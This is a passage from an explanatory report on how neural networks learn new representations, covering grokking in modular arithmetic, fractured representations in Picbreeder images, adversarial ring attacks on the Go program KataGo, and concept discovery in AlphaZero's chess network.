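A network can learn only the pattern of relations between the symbols in these tables. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is therefore the same task for it as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. The same correspondence holds modulo 5, where the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3. Replacing each power with its exponent (0, 1, 2 or 3) turns 2 × 4 = 3 into 1 + 2 = 3, so multiplication becomes addition modulo 4. Power and colleagues saw signs of such a pattern when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers lay along a loop, in steps of 8.

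### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what that loop was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then analysed how the trained network worked internally.

The network represents each number as an angle. It picks a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and stores the number a as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

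cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b on the clock gets the highest score. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, for a total of 390. The answer 1 is at 30 degrees, so the difference is 360 degrees and the score is 1. The answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock from 1, scores -1.

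With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbouring answers would be hard to tell apart. At k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network avoids this by using five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about -2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by changing the network. Each answer's final score is a sum over directions in the network's activations, and the description implies that only ten of these should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing everything outside these ten directions halved the loss. Removing the ten raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely (4.73). The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the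 network with simple formulas in sines and cosines. This raised the loss by 3 per cent and didn't change accuracy.

This is much better evidence than a probe gives, and it is hard to think of a clearer case of a new framing. The network began with 113 unrelated symbols and ended up with angles, which appear in neither its inputs nor its training answers. The pairs 100 + 50 and 20 + 17 lead to nearly the same internal values, although they share no symbols. The framing is new only to the network, since mathematicians have known these identities for centuries. The network had only one task, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could reuse its angles on another, which full abstraction requires.

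### Watching the method form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what method the trained network used, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while the test score is still flat.

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the trigonometric method takes shape.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing from the output. It rises when the network starts to depend on them for examples it had previously memorised.

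For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from recalling the training answers to computing them with trigonometry. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

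For about 8,000 epochs, then, the network was acquiring a new frame, and neither score showed it. The test score was still bad when the method was already largely in place, whereas in the orbit experiments a model could score well without having learned Newton's law.

The measures are limited because they require knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

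The same review reports an explanation by Varma and others, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. Weight decay favours whichever produces the same output with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while applying a general method to more examples doesn't, so weight decay favours the general method once there is enough data. Varma and others confirmed a prediction of this account, that a grokked network can lose the general method and go back to memorising if it trains further on too small a dataset.

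### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in their other networks, but another method also works. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the method of adding angles the Clock, and they found a different one, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but instead of adding the angles it finds the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2, 10 + 3 and 9 + 4 all make 1 o'clock, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The lines divide the disc into slices, which gives the method its name.

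This method has a weakness. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the first pair makes 6 and the second makes 8. In general, the further apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the signal. The scores for an answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

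and the extra factor gives the Pizza away. In one of their networks, after the researchers had isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. That circle alone gave the right answer for only 32.8 per cent of pairs. Three circles together reached 91.4 per cent, because they have their weak spots in different places, and the complete network was perfect.

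The method a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock must multiply quantities from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ordinary units that turn negative sums into zero. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention mechanism, the networks switched quite sharply from Clock to Pizza, and accuracy on unseen pairs was perfect before and after the switch. This is another example of the underdetermination problem, but here researchers can identify the competing solutions.

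The Clock and the Pizza combine the same variables in different ways, so I would call them two methods within one framework, but many networks did not have the circular embeddings that both methods use. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers with perfect test accuracy had them, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The cut-off for "circular" was strict, so some networks that missed it may still have used circles in part. Researchers understand the trigonometric method very well, but we shouldn't assume it is the usual solution.

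### Lazy and rich training

Why does the new representation come so late? One answer starts from a distinction between two ways in which a network can lower its loss. Write f(x, θ) for the output on input x when the weights are θ, and θ₀ for the weights at the start. In lazy training,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. These responses act as fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts how much each of them counts. In rich training the approximation fails, because the features themselves change.

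Consider a network that only multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output is abx, and its one internal feature is ax. If both weights start at 10, the output is 100x. To reach a target of 101x, each weight only has to move to about 10.05. The feature changes by 0.5%, and the formula is almost exact. If both weights start at 0.1, the output is 0.01x. Raising it by the same amount, to 1.01x, requires each weight to grow to about 1.005. The feature becomes ten times larger, and the formula gives a new output of only 0.19x.

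Rich training can make an existing feature grow, which does not by itself create a new variable. In a network with many units, it can also change what each unit responds to. In this report's terms, lazy training finds better values within the frame set by the starting weights, so a new framing requires rich training.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it starts out lazy, relying on its initial features, and later becomes rich, learning new ones. Their main example is a small network learning the square of one particular combination of its D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples for this, while a network that learns features needs about D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. When the number of examples is between these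 two amounts, the network can fit them with its initial features, but it generalises only after its units have aligned with the right combination.

To test this, the researchers multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. A large α makes training lazy, as the starting weights of 10 did, because small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the training data. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and decreasing it made grokking disappear. This worked on images of handwritten digits and on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the transformer, changing α alone removed the delay almost entirely, so the delay is not essential to learning modular addition. However, the learning curves don't show whether the faster network arrived at the same angles.

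This account competes with those based on weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked grokking to the overall size of the weights, and used this link to induce grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar technique. But Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They explain the earlier results by arguing that large starting weights make training lazy. They accept that weight decay can amplify grokking, perhaps by pushing a network out of the lazy regime.

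Later theory has mostly built on the lazy-to-rich account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows mathematically how a network quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards the rich one. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, which engineers can avoid by using smaller initial weights or larger targets. The causal role of weight size is less settled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which is mainly about networks that lose the ability to learn new features, still describes it as unclear.

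*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed throughout training. A late jump in test accuracy can therefore happen without any new features, so the jump alone doesn't show that a network has learned a new representation. The evidence that a network learns one for modular addition comes almost entirely from analysis of its weights.

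### The same picture from two networks

The networks that add angles are tidy inside, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025; this is a different Kumar) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that other networks with perfect output may not be. They suspect that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

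Kumar, Clune and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, while an evolutionary program made random changes to the small network behind each image. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The researchers converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

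Each network's only input is a position, so each unit's activity across positions forms a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, no pictures are symmetric until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network widened the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, every weight the researchers varied distorted the skull in a way that had no recognisable meaning.

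A representation that seems messy unit by unit can be orderly in some combination of units, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues got the same outcome when they tried other combinations and when they varied the weights in random directions. I think a more serious objection is that the network was trained on every pixel of its one image, so there were no unseen examples on which a better representation, such as one that treated symmetry as a rule, could have helped. They acknowledge that a network trained on a great many skulls might unify its representation, possibly through something like grokking, but they leave that experiment to others.

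The comparison also changes several things at once. Human visitors guided the evolution, and the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. In an earlier study, Woolley and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull paper, used the same evolutionary program to target Picbreeder images directly, without human visitors. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so gradient descent is probably not the only cause of the difference. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with AI models in place of the visitors. The models produced a skull that was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but it lacked separate controls for the eyes or mouth.

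Two papers from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can do better with some help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, reset its other weights and trained it again. Many of the internal pictures then became symmetric, though less consistently than in the original. They also repeatedly removed duplicate units from a fully connected network, retraining it each time, until 343 of its 5,477 weights were left. This also produced more symmetry, but three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not. The benefit peaked at a different number of layers for each image.

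In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the skull paper, train a second network alongside the first. The second network tries to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and the first is penalized when this fails. The penalty is meant to favor regular patterns, which are easier to compress than arbitrary ones. When the network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, this method made its internal pictures visibly more regular.

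They also tried the method on division modulo 97, where there are unseen examples that a better representation can help the network get right. Combined with weight decay, the penalty cut the median number of steps to grokking by a factor of about 12, and without weight decay it could cut it by a factor of more than 100. Each step takes more compute because the second network also has to train. But this is the best evidence so far that pushing a network towards a regular representation can make it generalise sooner, which the skull experiment couldn't test.

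### Why training finds such features

A network can do modular addition efficiently by representing numbers as angles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it can then combine rotations instead of storing an answer for every pair. That efficiency doesn't explain why gradient descent finds this solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that many analyses assume sines and cosines from the start, and instead tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data and the first steps of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a three-stage process in which the network first has a noisy version of the right frequencies, and weight decay then prunes the others.

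Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) ask a more general question in *How are linear representations learned?* Suppose a network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for "square rather than circle". The same subtraction for blue shapes gives a second direction. If the two are parallel, the network represents shape the same way whatever the colour. Yang and colleagues measure this with α (unrelated to the output scale above), the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. They call this "abstraction", a narrower use of the word than this report's.

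The score affects how well a linear probe transfers to new examples. Suppose someone trains a probe to recognise shape on red examples only and then uses it on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error is about Φ(−sα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures how well separated the blue shapes are. If s is 2, the error is 2 per cent when α is 1, 16 per cent when α is 0.5, and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when α is 0.

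For a simplified network without nonlinear units, Yang and colleagues can calculate the whole course of α during training. It ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y describe the inputs and the targets. Each is the strength of the part that depends on a particular pairing of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. If the targets simply name the shape and the colour, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1, however messy the inputs are. If νₓ is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, α ends at 0.67. So a network in this model comes to treat shape as one thing to the extent that its inputs or its task do. The scale of the starting weights doesn't affect the endpoint, but it controls how high α gets along the way.

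The exact solution depends on strong assumptions, including two yes-or-no concepts, symmetric data and an output layer that is always optimal. It also takes the concepts as given, so it can describe how a network comes to represent shape consistently, but not how the network would discover a variable like the angle in modular addition.

### Larger models

Nanda and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to larger models. Their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network trained on a single task, and their progress measures apply only to that task. Large models perform many tasks and presumably use many circuits for them.

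Grokking in its classic form also depends on a small dataset that the network sees thousands of times. Power et al. and Nanda et al. both found that the gap between training and test loss disappears with enough data. A large language model sees most of its training text only a few times, so its overall loss is unlikely to drop sharply late in training. New representations could still form gradually without visibly affecting the loss, or form late in areas where examples are scarce.

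Kumar, Clune and colleagues worry about those areas because there are few examples in research at the edge of knowledge. Their direct evidence from large models is thin, though. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this to mean that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They reply that better coverage can either mend a fracture or hide it, and the skull shows that hiding one is possible. But then correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, so only evidence from inside the models can test it.

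Nikankin and others, cited by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each covering a limited range of numbers, instead of one general algorithm. Yang and colleagues predicted from theory that nonlinear units make a concept's direction less consistent across contexts, and they found signs of this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, and DINOv3, an image model. Bypassing the nonlinearities made linear probes generalise better. This suggests that part of the inconsistency researchers find when they probe a large model comes from their choice of layer. A concept that looks fractured after the nonlinearity may look more unified just before it.

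## Superhuman Go and chess programs

Researchers can check a modular addition network on every possible pair of inputs, but Go and chess have far too many positions for that. People mostly judge these programs by whether they win. A program can therefore be stronger than any human and still misjudge a kind of position that its opponents rarely create. It could also have learned distinctions that no human player makes. Researchers have reported such misjudgments in Go and such distinctions in chess, in programs that learned in much the same way.

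In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19×19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent can't capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other.

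### How KataGo lost to weak players

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu first published in 2019, has long been the strongest open-source Go program. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search then tries out those moves, which gives better play than the network's first guess. KataGo plays against itself in this way, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by the same basic method. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

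*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to beat it. This adversary started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger versions, and then versions with more search, moving on as it started to win.

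The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary against the protected version. The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and the adversary captures it.

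The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. It often lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring.

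The adversary is a bad Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, describes how Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The adversary therefore won by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, not by being a stronger player. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

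### Counting liberties around a loop

In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu offered a theory about what goes wrong. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, meaning most of its layers update each point of the board using only that point and its neighbours. Information about a distant stone therefore has to travel from point to point through many layers. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to carry a running total from stone to stone.

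In a row of three stones on an otherwise empty part of the board, the end stones have three liberties each and the middle stone has two. The middle stone receives a 3 from each side and adds its own 2, giving the correct total of 8. If a ring of stones also has 8 liberties, a total travelling clockwise reaches 8 after one lap. Nothing marks the liberties already counted, so the total reaches 16 after a second lap. This overcounting would make a group that is about to die seem to have plenty of liberties.

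To avoid this, a network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. Wu compares this to a common programming mistake, in which a procedure works on tree-like structures but fails when a path leads back to its start. Large, weak rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a network trained on ordinary self-play would gain little from learning the more complicated method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers can recognise them.

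The best evidence for the double-counting theory comes from edited positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while keeping the group inside it surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. The error also didn't seem to depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the group inside. This is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error, but many faulty procedures besides double counting would fail only on loops. Wu described double counting as a hypothesis and gave a probability of over 70 per cent that something like it was happening.

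Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, each of which holds one value for every point of the board. A later version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels and in a similar way. These channels are therefore probably involved in the error, but the comparison doesn't show that they hold a count of liberties. Overwriting them with their values from the broken-ring position would test whether they cause the error.

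In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu is less specific and adds that people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake. His example concerns false eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it and threaten to capture them, which forces the owner to fill the eye. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false when the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a loop with two eyes that look false. The group lives because the stones on either side of each eye also connect the other way around the loop, so the opponent can't cut them off.

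The two explanations predict different errors. Double counting would make a ring look safer than it is, which fits the games KataGo lost, while the rule about eyes would make a living ring look dead. A network could easily have both faults.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on some games that started from positions with rings. These made up 0.08 per cent of its training games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

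In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. They then trained a new adversary against each repaired program.

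| Program | Ring attack's win rate | Visits used by the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 97% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, some ring positions in training | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more ring positions | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more ring positions again | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
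| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, no special defence | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. The rise between May and December 2023, for example, doesn't mean KataGo got worse. More search still helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary won only 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

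After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had already met. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It also learned to attack rings, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so the repair had made KataGo considerably harder to beat. The attacks mostly differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another.

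The transformer is more useful for explaining the error. It played at the level of top humans, but it lost most games to an adversary trained against it. It also lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, and suggest that self-play is a more likely cause because a program that only plays itself may not explore enough. This weakens the part of Wu's theory that depends on convolution. The rest of the theory could still be right, because a transformer that can process the whole board at once still has to work out which stones are connected and count each liberty once. It also learned from games that contained just as few rings.

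Mixing convolutional and transformer layers has given more promising results, but these come from tests on old attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) inserted transformer layers between convolutional ones and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the games that the original adversary had played, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24 per cent for the mixed network and 70 per cent for a purely convolutional one. KataGo also did very well against old attacks after each repair, but the other repairs failed when tested against a new adversary.

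KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreads in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

KataGo's other weaknesses suggest that rings are not unique. Tseng and colleagues found an attack in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no reason. It then can't take a stone back because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. The network receives the superko setting as an input, but its predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the setting in these positions. The setting almost never affects the best move in ordinary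 games.

### Whether KataGo has a concept of a living group

KataGo judges ordinary fights better than professionals do, and breaking a ring of stones is enough to restore its judgement. The problem may therefore be a gap in a concept that KataGo otherwise has. It could hardly play at this level without some way of representing whether a group is safe. Because almost every fight is new, something inside it must also carry over from one fight to another.

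But the rule for liberties contains no special case for rings. Someone who understands that a group dies when its last liberty is filled can apply this to a ring without having seen one. One participant in the discussion with Wu argued that KataGo had instead learned a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" liberties. This is accurate if Wu's theory is right. The running total would be a real abstraction, since the network uses it in all kinds of fights, but it would measure the number of liberties met along the way, counting repeats. Although this equals the true number for most groups, it would be a mistake to call it a correct concept with one missing fact.

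The history of the repairs also fits this interpretation. KataGo seems to have learned to handle many particular kinds of ring. If it had already had the right concept and only failed to apply it to rings, a modest number of examples might have fixed its play on most rings at once. Tseng and colleagues write that the strongest programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn.

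Wu's reply in the discussion under *Beyond the Board* is a reason for caution, because a program could recognise rings correctly and still lose some fights around them if it had not practised them. These fights can involve eyes of different sizes, shared liberties, a third group and many other complications, in an enormous number of combinations. Ordinary fights have just as many, but self-play explores those fairly well. Wu agrees that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to fights around rings, and that KataGo fails even in some cases that people consider simple. Those simple cases are the strongest evidence of a faulty concept. People also misjudge the two-headed dragon at first, but they usually understand it after a short explanation.

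Nobody has found the variable that KataGo uses, so the question is still open. The evidence so far favours the view that KataGo learned a substitute for the concept of liberties that works in almost all positions, rather than the true concept with exceptions where it fails.

### A direction that stands for a concept

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it could have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The final version was published in PNAS in 2025.

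One layer of the network produces a list of activations, z, for each chess position. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, represented by a list v of the same length. They measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding the results, which gives the score v·z.

For a concept that people already have, they can collect positions with and without it and look for a v that scores the first group higher. For an unknown concept there are no such labels, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search. When the search prefers one line of play over others, the positions along the chosen line should score higher than those along the rejected ones:

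v·z(chosen) > v·z(rejected)

Many directions can satisfy these conditions. The researchers pick the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and these were (4, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) and (2, 5, 2) on two rejected ones. The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the conditions, because it scores the chosen line 4 and the others 1 and 2. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

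This procedure yields a direction for almost any set of choices, even choices with nothing important in common. The 2025 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, compares the search for meaningful new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack. The researchers therefore filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers collected the positions that scored highest for a concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in them than the finished AlphaZero did. They trained this student to match the finished version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the others. If the student improved more than it did after other training, the positions had something in common that it could learn. This is a sensible requirement, but the student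 only sees positions and moves, never v itself. Its progress therefore shows that v picks out a useful set of positions, but not that AlphaZero uses v to choose its moves.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's own games and from human games through the same network. For each collection, they found the directions in which the activations vary most, then tried to reconstruct v from the first few. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may still know it. A grandmaster could know an idea that rarely comes up in practice or that opponents seldom allow.

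### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all among the world's strongest players. They first solved puzzles made from positions with high scores for the selected concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

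All four players did better on the last set of puzzles than on the first. In the 2023 version, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each player had 36 or 48 puzzles across the three stages, so each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. The last player's gain was one more correct answer. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen.

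The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who had seen AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved as well, because they would have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. Players can more easily consider a quiet or strange-looking move once they know that the answer is often one. The last set of puzzles could also have been a little easier. The results suggest that some very strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero's choices in unfamiliar positions from a few examples. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect, and the puzzle results don't measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

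It is harder to say whether the grandmasters learned a new concept in the sense of a new framing. A plan that combines familiar ideas in an unusual way, or gives one of them much more weight than people do, could pass both filters. In Boden's terms, that would be exploration within an existing space. The grandmasters learned quickly and without any new vocabulary, which suggests that these ideas were fairly close to ones they already had. The filters also select for such ideas, because they discard anything a weaker network can't learn from examples.

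AlphaZero may contain less familiar concepts that this method would miss. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but the lower accuracy does not establish this, since the deeper layers could still hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

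### What strength depends on

The evidence for KataGo's weakness is much stronger than the evidence for AlphaZero's new concepts. Anyone with a copy of the old KataGo can reproduce the weakness, while the evidence for new concepts rests on four people and a definition of novelty that one can reasonably dispute. Timbers and others, whom Wang and colleagues cite, also trained an adversary that won 65 per cent of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing Go with 800 visits of search, so the difference isn't simply between a good program and a bad one.

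Self-play can account for both results. A program keeps the distinctions that help it win games against itself. A subtle plan in chess can decide many of those games, whether or not people have a name for it. Counting a liberty twice instead of once changes the result of almost no games, although beginners learn the difference in their first lesson. The Othello networks similarly tended to merge boards that allowed the same legal moves. How basic a concept seems to people is therefore a poor guide to whether a strong program has learned it. A higher rating from ordinary games would not have revealed the problem with rings.

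## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

Go programs output only moves and estimates, so researchers had to infer KataGo's flawed concept of a liberty from the positions it misjudged. A language model can state a rule in words along with its answer, and researchers have compared the two on puzzles made of coloured grids.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each grid at most 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to ideas that are close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

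People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as text, with a number for each colour. Blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and the intended rules never depend on them.

### Three rules for one puzzle

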